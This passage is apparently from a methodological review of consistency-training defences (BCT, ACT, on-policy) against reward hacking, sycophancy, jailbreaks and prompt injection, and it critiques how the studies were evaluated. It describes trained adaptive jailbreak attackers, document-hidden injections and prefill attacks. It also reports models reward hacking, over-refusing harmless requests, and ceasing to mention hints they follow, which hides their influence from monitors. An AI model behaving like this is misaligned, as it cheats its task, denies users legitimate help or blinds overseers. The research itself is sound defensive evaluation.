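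The obvious control is $k=1$, where each method has only one answer to choose from. The table shows how reward hacking by Llama 3.1 8B changed under three methods at different values of $k$.

| Method | 1 answer | 2 answers | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | −17.1% | −12.2% | −19.5% | −17.0% | −9.8% |
| Diverse-Decoding | −14.6% | +9.8% | +4.9% | −7.3% | −9.8% |
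| Self-Rewarding | −22.0% | −11.9% | −7.3% | 0.0% | −7.3% |

Having more options to choose from did not steadily improve the results, so selection is unlikely to explain the fall. The individual figures are also much less informative than they look, because they seem to reflect small numbers of cases. The starting rate of 22.78% equals 41 cases out of 180, and almost every change in the table is a multiple of 1/41. The best result is therefore probably a drop from 41 cases to 32, which could easily happen by chance.

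In a larger control, called greedy self-training, the model wrote one answer to each prompt by always picking the most likely next token. The team then trained it on those answers without scoring or filtering them. They ran this control 20 times for each kind of misbehaviour. The table shows the average change in percentage points, next to the range for the five methods that choose, filter, score or rewrite answers.

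| Misbehaviour | Greedy self-training | Five consistency methods |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −7.1 | −27.7 to −1.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −0.8 | −5.3 to +0.2 |
| Spurious correlation | +1.2 | −3.9 to +2.5 |
| Sycophancy | −0.7 | −1.7 to +7.8 |

Three of the five methods reduced reward hacking no more than the control did, so training on the model's own answers may account for all of their effect. Diverse-Decoding, which compares answers produced in different ways, reduced reward hacking by 28.9 points more than the control in matched runs, so its effect can't come from that training alone.

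Africa and Mani conclude that selection and refinement contribute to the rise in sycophancy, since the control's average hardly changed, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Sycophancy fell in only 30% of the control's runs, well within the range for the five methods. The control also generated its answers without randomness, while most of the methods sampled theirs. Multi-View, which filters answers for agreement across formats, is the fairest comparison because it didn't use randomness either. Its sycophancy result was 7.2 points worse than the control's, but the difference (p = 0.042) would not be significant after correcting for the number of methods compared.

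#### Distribution shift

Since selection explained so little, Africa and Mani propose *distribution shift* as the main cause: the answers used for training differ as a group from those the model would normally give. They define the shift as

$$\Delta_{\text{dist}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(Q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right],$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the model's normal answers to prompt $x$, $Q$ is the distribution of the training answers, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$.

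The source of the answers mattered, which is some evidence about what caused the gain. The reduction in reward hacking rose from 19.5% to 39.0% when half of the answers were replaced with ones from another 8B model, but fell from 24.9% to 2.4% when the replacements came from a 70B model. However, both starting figures come from training with nothing replaced, so the difference of more than five points between them gives an idea of the noise.

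The case for distribution shift rests mostly on ruling out other explanations, and the definition doesn't fit all of the evidence well. When Self-Confidence has only one answer to choose from, the model trains on its own sampled answers, changed only by sampling settings that favour likely words. The shift should then be fairly small, yet the reported effect was about as large as when there were more answers to choose from. The team also had no control trained on unrelated harmless data, so we can't tell from the results whether the effect comes from training on the model's own answers or from further fine-tuning in general. Africa and Mani acknowledge that they don't yet have a complete causal account.

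#### Signs of lost ability

The largest drops in reward hacking, 55.2 and 48.5 points, came from the two methods that train directly on pairs of prompts. Models trained with these methods scored 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while those trained with the other methods averaged about 52%. A model that can no longer do the task will also cheat less often, and the coding part of the test counted failed attempts separately from cheating.

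Lost ability could also explain why sycophancy rose under the same two methods. A model that can't calculate a greatest common divisor is less able to correct a user who gets it wrong. This is only a suspicion, because the paper's breakdown of MMLU scores by base model is hard to reconcile with its breakdown by method. An evaluator could test it by comparing how often each model solves the arithmetic problems when the user suggests no answer.

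#### The rise in harmful compliance

The team also ran StrongREJECT, which none of the training had targeted. The average score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is most harmful, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. A higher score is worse according to both the main text and the benchmark's definition, although one passage in the appendix describes the rise as an improvement in safety. Any report of such a score should state which direction is safer.

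The rise is too consistent to be chance, but its cause is uncertain. A starting score of 0.003 doesn't necessarily mean the models were refusing. Narrow training on arithmetic or restaurant reviews may have left them unable to write a useful answer to anything else, and further training may have restored that ability. Refusal rates before and after the further training would help settle this, as would the StrongREJECT score of the greedy control. Without these measurements, the result is a good reason to test for harmful compliance after consistency training, but not evidence that the training weakened the models' refusals.

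### When to retest

The team that trains the next version of a model will check the properties it is trying to improve, but it may not check an incidental gain. Cui and colleagues found that later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer harmless prompts but were also less safe. If a security gain depends partly on general caution, making the model more helpful could easily remove it.

Any further training, even on harmless data, is a reason to retest, and so is a change in the order of training. In the entrenchment study, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed it in the instruction-tuned version. A result also may not hold in a larger model. At 70B, reward hacking fell in none of ten runs and rose by 23 points on average, the reverse of the usual result in smaller models. Two large models and one random seed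 are too few to establish a general effect of size, but the result shows why Africa and Mani advise repeating safety tests after consistency training, especially when the scale changes.

Some changes don't involve training by the team. A new system prompt can alter refusals as much as it did for Llama 2. A provider may also update a model without telling its customers. Röttger and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same prompts on two occasions and got slightly different answers, even with the temperature at zero. The evaluator should record the model version and date of each test, and repeat the test from time to time even if nothing seems to have changed.

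Running a small static set of attacks on every release, with the same judge, takes little effort. If attack success rises, the gain may be gone. If it doesn't, the team still needs to run a new search for adaptive attacks before anyone relies on the old result against adaptive attackers. The team needs new benign controls only if it wants to claim again that the method caused the difference.

### Matching results to conclusions

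The patterns below apply only if the evaluator has corrected for judge errors and the differences are larger than chance would explain. More than one row may fit the results.

| Pattern of results | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|
| Static attacks succeed less often, but adaptive attacks succeed as often as before | The old prompts no longer fit. The gain applies only to attackers who copy known jailbreaks |
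| Attack success falls equally in the trained model and the benign control | Fine-tuning in general caused the gain |
| Attack success stays level in the trained model but rises in the benign control | The method prevented a loss that other training would have caused |
| Attack success falls, and harmless refusals rise as much as under a cautious system prompt | The model refuses more of everything |
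| Attack success falls and capability scores drop, but refusals don't rise | The model has lost ability |
| An equally capable model trained without the method resists just as well | General capability explains the gain |
| The method works equally well without its distinctive step | Another part of the training caused the gain |
| Only the attacks that the mechanism should stop succeed less often, and they work again when researchers reverse the mechanism | The intended mechanism is probably responsible, and the claim should cover only those attacks |
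| Every attack family succeeds less often than in the control, with no loss of helpfulness or ability | The gain is probably real and broad, but the proposed mechanism doesn't fully explain it |
| The gain disappears after the next round of training | The earlier result was true of that version only |

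## Consistency training as a worked example

Consistency training shows how much a method's security results can change as the tests get harder. Researchers first used it to stop irrelevant hints from swaying a model's answers. Others then applied it to jailbreaks, and in 2026 several teams tested it in new ways, including against attackers trained to break the resulting models. One of its two main versions looked clearly better against fixed jailbreaks in 2025, but the other looked better against trained attackers a year later.

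### How the two versions work

A model may answer a question correctly, but switch to a wrong answer when the user hints at one and write plausible reasoning to support it. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) introduced a method against this, *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT). It has three steps:

1. Give the model a question without any hint (the *clean* prompt) and save its answer.
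2. Add a hint, such as the user's preference for a wrong option (the *wrapped* prompt).
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved answer to the wrapped prompt.

If the saved answer consists of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta\left(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,p_{\text{wrapped}}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each token.

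Consistency training doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers, because the target is the model's own answer to a clean prompt, one without the biasing text. The paper tested nine kinds of biased reasoning and found that training on one reduced the other eight. The effect might extend to jailbreaks, since they also add text that changes the model's answer. However, the model learns only to repeat its clean behaviour, so training can entrench that behaviour if it is bad, as Africa and Mani found.

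Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, added a second version, *activation consistency training* (ACT), which works on the model's activations instead of its words. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\right\|^2\right],$$

where $h_{\theta,t,l}$ stands for the activations at token $t$ and layer $l$, $\theta$ for the weights in training and $\theta_0$ for the original weights, which stay fixed.

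For example, the clean prompt might be "What is 2 + 2?" with the options 4 and 5. The wrapped prompt is the same text preceded by a sentence claiming that a maths expert usually picks the second option. The loss compares activations only at the final tokens that the two prompts share. Suppose the activations at one token in one layer are $(1,\,0)$ for the clean prompt and $(0.4,\,0.8)$ for the wrapped one (real models use thousands of numbers here). The squared distance is $0.6^2+0.8^2=1$. Training adjusts the weights to shrink this distance, so that the model begins its answer in nearly the same state as it would without the claim about the expert.

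Irpan and colleagues first checked the idea without any training, by copying the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B while it processed wrapped prompts. The model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

Both versions worked about equally well against sycophancy. On Gemma 3 27B, the share of questions on which the model resisted a wrong suggestion rose from 67.8% to 79.5% with BCT and 80.1% with ACT, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash already resisted 86.0% of the time and improved only to 89.2% with BCT and 86.7% with ACT.

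### The first jailbreak results

Irpan and colleagues trained a separate set of models to resist jailbreaks. They took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and wrapped each in several jailbreaks. They kept the pairs where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken one, leaving 830 to 1,330 examples per model. These runs trained directly on jailbreak pairs, so the method was retargeted and the gain in jailbreak resistance was not incidental. The team also chose training settings partly by jailbreak scores on validation data.

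On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of jailbreaks on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, from 67.8% to 2.9%. The table averages the ClearHarm results with those from a second set of jailbreaks, and separately averages the results from two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Training of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jailbreak ASR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
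| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Fine-tuning on an older model's answers | 12.6% | 85.1% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 5.8% | 73.8% |

BCT stopped far more attacks than ACT, but the model refused about a quarter of the harmless requests, up from 6%. General caution could therefore explain part of the gain. Irpan and colleagues note that some other BCT settings gave smaller safety gains with less over-refusal, and they expect adding harmless examples to the training data to help.

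The model in the third row was also trained on answers to jailbreaks, but Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote them, so the training lacked the step that distinguishes BCT. It still achieved most of the reduction. On Gemma 3 4B, the same substitution did much better than BCT on ClearHarm, with an ASR of 3.9% against 33.7%. So most of the effect probably comes from training the model to refuse jailbroken requests, whoever wrote the refusals. The advantage of BCT is that developers don't have to write new refusals or reuse outdated ones when their policy changes.

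The attacks were static and included both jailbreaks used in training and others that were not. Irpan and colleagues don't report results for the two kinds separately, so we can't tell how much of the gain extends to new jailbreaks. The judge, a prompted Gemini model, is less of a concern. The team agreed with it on 91% of 80 difficult answers when checking whether the tested model had complied with a harmful request, but agreement was only 79% for refusals of harmless requests.

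### Training on one threat and testing another

Irpan and colleagues had a large set of jailbreaks and models trained only against sycophancy, but they tested each group of models only on the problem it was trained against. Running the jailbreaks on the sycophancy-trained models would have tested whether that training also improved resistance to jailbreaks.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether training Gemma 3 27B against one threat helps with another. They used BCT and MLPCT, a relative of ACT that matches activations inside the MLP layers (the blocks between attention steps that process each token separately). They report that training with MLPCT on sycophancy improved the model's performance on jailbreaks, and that training with BCT on jailbreaks reduced sycophancy.

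The first result is the closest this line of work comes to an incidental gain, because the training data contained hints about answers but no jailbreaks. The second suggests that the two problems are related, but sycophancy isn't a security property, so we can learn little about attackers from it.

In a forum post about the work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues say that they "cherry-picked" the strongest method for each threat before testing it on the others. They chose each method by its results on the threat it was trained against, not by how well it transferred, so the selection is less damaging than it sounds. But the transfer result covers only the selected methods. The post also names a different benefit of sycophancy-trained MLPCT, resistance to *prefill attacks*, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. Either effect would be an incidental gain, but a team trying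 to reproduce the result would need to know which to look for.

Gemma models can start to produce text that resembles distress when a user repeatedly rejects their answers. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to make the model stay calm, but this training also made it worse at refusing jailbreaks. They plausibly suggest that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, whereas it should stop engaging when a request is dangerous.

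A team that wants to know whether its own method transfers has to test that method. ACT and MLPCT changed the model's activations in similar directions, but BCT changed them in a different direction, so a gain from MLPCT is weak evidence about BCT. The abstract for the conference version of *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* rightly claims transfer only "in certain cases".

### Training on the model's own attempts

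BCT trains a model to copy a fixed answer, so the model might learn the wording of its training examples without learning to ignore jailbreaks in general. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* proposes a remedy. At each step, the model in training (the student) writes its own answer to the jailbroken prompt. A frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) sees only the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. The training signal for token $t$ is

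$$\delta_t=\log \pi_\theta\left(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,p_{\text{wrapped}}\right)-\log \pi_T\left(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,p_{\text{clean}}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. Suppose the student begins with "Sure", to which it gives a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives it 0.001. Then $\delta_t=\log 500\approx 6.2$, and training makes that word much less likely. When the two models agree about a token, $\delta_t$ is zero. The student thus gets corrections on the mistakes it currently makes, and nobody has to prepare answers in advance.

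On sycophancy, the method reduced the average rate at which models chose the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning on saved answers reduced it to 11.2%.

For jailbreaks, the researchers trained on 100 pairs and then attacked the models in two ways. The static test used one prewritten jailbreak for each request. For the adaptive test, they trained a separate attacker against each model, rewarding it when the model's answer got a high StrongREJECT score. The attacker practised on 15 requests and then had 40 attempts at each of 83 others, in eight sessions of five. The table gives the share of requests on which an attack succeeded, along with each model's score on a set of mathematics problems.

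| Model | Training | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 31.6% | 95% | 89.2% |
| | BCT | 0.0% | 16.9% | 87.6% |
| | On-policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 37.8% | 100% | 80.8% |
| | BCT | 4.1% | 12.0% | 57.4% |
| | On-policy | 0.0% | 1.2% | 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 36.2% | 94% | 90.6% |
| | BCT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| | On-policy | 1.1% | 0.0% | 88.4% |

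The two methods scored almost the same on the static test, but their results differed clearly against the trained attacker on both Qwen models. This is a good reason to run adaptive tests even when static scores are close to perfect.

The abstract reports defence success of about 99% for on-policy training and 87% for BCT. The adaptive results in the table average 99.6% and 90.4%, and another passage gives BCT an average ASR of 5%, so the size of BCT's disadvantage is uncertain. BCT's average also includes gpt-oss-20b, which resisted every attack after BCT but solved only 6.8% of the mathematics problems. It scored 3.5% on a set of multiple-choice science questions, far below chance, so it was probably failing to answer. Its perfect defence score is therefore a sign of lost ability. Excluding this model, BCT's average defence success is 85.6%.

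On-policy training also had side effects. It reduced Qwen3-8B's mathematical ability about as much as BCT did, and it lowered Qwen3-4B's score on an instruction-following test from 84.3% to 68.4%. The phrase "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title is much more accurate for some of these models than for others.

gpt-oss-20b may have collapsed more because of the training settings than because of BCT itself. The researchers trained BCT at ten times the learning rate they used for on-policy training, and they describe the jailbreak training data as harmful requests only. In a separate study, discussed next, two of the same researchers and a colleague applied BCT to the same model but mixed in harmless instructions. That version resisted a trained attacker just as well and still scored 80.7% on MMLU, close to its original 83.1%.

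The adaptive test was also fairly narrow, despite its 40 attempts. The training jailbreaks all used role-play or invented scenarios, and the attacker saw examples of this kind before writing its own. It could have written a different kind of attack, but it had little reason to if the examples worked. The researchers also used the same judge to train the attacker and to score the final attacks.

### Attackers trained against reasoning models

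*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares BCT with ACT on five reasoning models. Both methods used the same training pairs, about 100 jailbreaks for each model plus 100 harmless instructions. A harmful request and its jailbroken version often end in different words, so ACT compared only about six formatting tokens, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn.

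The attacker's design was much the same as in the on-policy study, and the team again trained a new attacker for each model and defence. Each cell shows the ASR under static attacks, then under the adaptive attacker.

| Model | No defence | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% → 94% | 0.0% → 1% | 4.5% → 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% → 100% | 18.4% → 30% | 0.0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% → 100% | 51.0% → 36% | 2.4% → 14% |
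| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% → 88% | 14.3% → 57% | 11.2% → 33% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% → 97% | 0.0% → 15% | 1.0% → 0% |

ACT held up better than BCT on four of the five models and equally well on GPT-OSS-20B. On Phi-4-reasoning and Gemma, the two methods did about equally well under static attacks. The trained attacker broke both on Gemma, but it broke BCT much more often. ACT's lead wasn't due only to the adaptive test, because ACT was already well ahead under static attacks on the two Qwen models.

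Against Qwen3-1.7B trained with BCT, the adaptive attacker succeeded on 36% of requests with 40 attempts at each, while a single prewritten jailbreak for each request succeeded on 51%. An adaptive attacker can also use the prewritten prompts, so the true adaptive rate should be at least 51%. The attacker had evidently not learned the best attacks on this model, and the other adaptive figures may be too low as well.

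Practice also helped the attacker. The adaptive figures cover 100 requests, including the 15 on which the attacker trained. Against BCT on Phi-4-reasoning, it succeeded on 67% of those 15 but only 6% of the other 85. Someone who wants help with a specific crime would practise on that request, so the higher figure may be closer to what that person could achieve. ACT did much better on the practice requests. The attacker succeeded on none of them against four of the five ACT models, but on 47% against Gemma.

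Comparing these figures with those for on-policy training doesn't show whether ACT or on-policy training is the better defence, even though both studies tested Qwen3-8B. BCT, which both studies also tested on that model, had an adaptive ASR of 12% in one and 30% in the other. The on-policy study counted an answer as a successful attack at a StrongREJECT score of 0.75, and Shah and colleagues at 0.5, so an answer scoring 0.625 would count as a success only in the second study. The judges and the training also differed.

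#### Why ACT might hold up better

Shah and colleagues suggest that BCT teaches a reasoning model to connect refusals with a certain kind of reasoning, while ACT affects the model before it starts to reason. To test this, they replaced each defended model's reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that led towards compliance. Models trained with ACT still refused at least 98% of the time, while most models trained with BCT followed the inserted reasoning and complied.

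The team also measured how ACT changed the models' activations, by averaging the difference between the trained and original models. Adding this difference to the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the ACT model made the jailbreaks work again. This is strong evidence that the change in activations causes the refusals. Adding the difference at moderate strengths caused almost no refusals of harmless prompts, but at the highest strength the model refused about 21% of them. The effect was clear in both directions only on the two Qwen models.

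Scores on MMLU, a test of general ability, fell by an average of 5.0 percentage points with ACT and 1.7 with BCT. MMLU doesn't contain harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, so it can't show whether ACT still causes as little over-refusal as Irpan and colleagues found. This matters because the new version stops far more attacks than theirs did, and some of that improvement could come from greater caution.

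#### Prompt injection

Shah and colleagues also retargeted the method to prompt injections by training further models on them. In this test, text hidden in a document is meant to make the model begin its answer with a particular word. The static figures below are averages across four types of fixed injection. The adaptive figures give the share of documents for which at least one of eight injections from a trained attacker succeeded.

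| Model | BCT, static | BCT, adaptive | ACT, static | ACT, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0% | 80.6% | 0.2% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5% | 94.4% | 0.7% | 59.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 3.1% | 98.1% | 2.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.6% | 57.4% | 39.3% | 37.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 17.8% | 42.6% | 34.2% | 49.5% |

The extra attempts explain only a small part of the increases. If each injection had an independent 2.5% chance of success, eight of them would succeed on about 18% of documents, far below the 94.4% for BCT on Qwen3-8B. (A second table in the paper differs slightly, with 100% for both defences on Gemma.)

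ACT stopped every adaptive jailbreak on Qwen3-8B but failed on more than half of the documents in this prompt injection test. Both tests used trained attackers, so a good adaptive result on jailbreaks can't substitute for one on prompt injection. BCT did better only on Phi-4-reasoning, but that model had mostly stopped working, and its accuracy on harmless classification tasks had fallen from 69.6% to 6.7%.

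The test was also simpler than real deployments. The models had no tools and nothing valuable to leak, and Shah and colleagues list agents as future work. They warn that attackers with access to the weights might get around both defences.

### Hints that the model stops mentioning

Besides training a model not to follow hints, BCT trains it not to mention them, a side effect that an attack success rate doesn't measure. The saved answers that BCT uses as targets never mention the hint, because the model wrote them without seeing it. This matters because a model that gives in to a hint sometimes mentions this in its reasoning, which lets a person or a monitoring program notice.

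Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested whether the two effects can occur separately. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B on one type of hint and tested them on six, including that one. For questions where the model changed to the hinted answer, they counted how often its response mentioned the hint. After BCT, both models mentioned the hint much less often, both for the type used in training and on average for the other five. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT didn't significantly reduce how often those other hints changed the answer, so the model kept following them but mentioned them less often.

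The team also used the same procedure to train control models on pairs of identical prompts without hints, which gave them nothing to learn to ignore. Comparing BCT with these controls showed that the consistency objective caused the drop in mentions, not fine-tuning in general.

One possible objection to the measure is that some answers changed by chance, because the team sampled one answer with the hint and one without. If BCT removed many of the real cases of influence, chance would account for a larger share of the remaining changes, and the model would have no reason to mention the hint when its answer changed by chance. This can't explain much of the result for GPT-OSS-20B on the other five hints, where answers changed about as often as before.

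Imran and colleagues propose an alternative that rewards only the final choice. Let $p$ be the share of sampled answers that follow the hint, $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share that choose the same option without the hint, and $T$ equal 1 if a particular answer follows the hint and 0 otherwise. The reward for that answer is

$$r=-(p-p_{\text{ref}})(T-p).$$

If 40% of answers choose the hinted option when the hint is present and 5% do when it is absent, an answer that follows the hint gets $-0.35\times0.6=-0.21$, and one that resists it gets $+0.14$. Mentioning the hint does not directly affect the reward. This method reduced the influence of new hints at least as well as BCT, without significantly reducing how often the models mentioned them. However, GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the hint used in training less often.

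These experiments used hints in multiple-choice questions, not attacks. But if BCT has the same effect on prompt injections, a developer who monitors a model's reasoning could lose a warning sign in the cases where the attack succeeds. An evaluator testing BCT on a monitored system should therefore measure both how often attacks succeed and how often the model mentions the successful ones.

### Which claims the studies support

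None of these studies shows that the method can be relied on, because none tested a complete system with its other safeguards. Irpan and colleagues, Shah and colleagues and the on-policy researchers also compared models trained with the method to models without that training, but not to models fine-tuned on matched benign data. Their results therefore can't show how much of the change would have occurred with any fine-tuning.

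| Study | Strongest claim supported | Most important missing test |
|---|---|---|
| Irpan and colleagues | Fewer static successes, with substantial over-refusal after BCT on Gemini | Adaptive attacks, and separate scores for jailbreaks not used in training |
| Gautam and colleagues | At most fewer static successes, for one method on one model | Adaptive attacks on the sycophancy-trained model |
| *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* | Fewer adaptive successes, for role-play jailbreaks | Attack families outside the training data, and harmless requests that look harmful |
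| Shah and colleagues, jailbreaks | Fewer adaptive successes, most clearly for ACT | Harmless requests that look harmful |
| Shah and colleagues, prompt injection | Fewer adaptive successes on some models, but with high remaining rates | Agents that use tools |
| Imran and colleagues | None of the four, because the study contains no attacks | The same measurement with prompt injections |

The claim that reducing sycophancy also makes a model harder to jailbreak has the least support, but it would matter most to a team working on sycophancy. To test it, the team would need several models trained only against sycophancy, with settings chosen by sycophancy scores alone, and a benign control for each. The team could then use a trained attacker like the one in the on-policy study.
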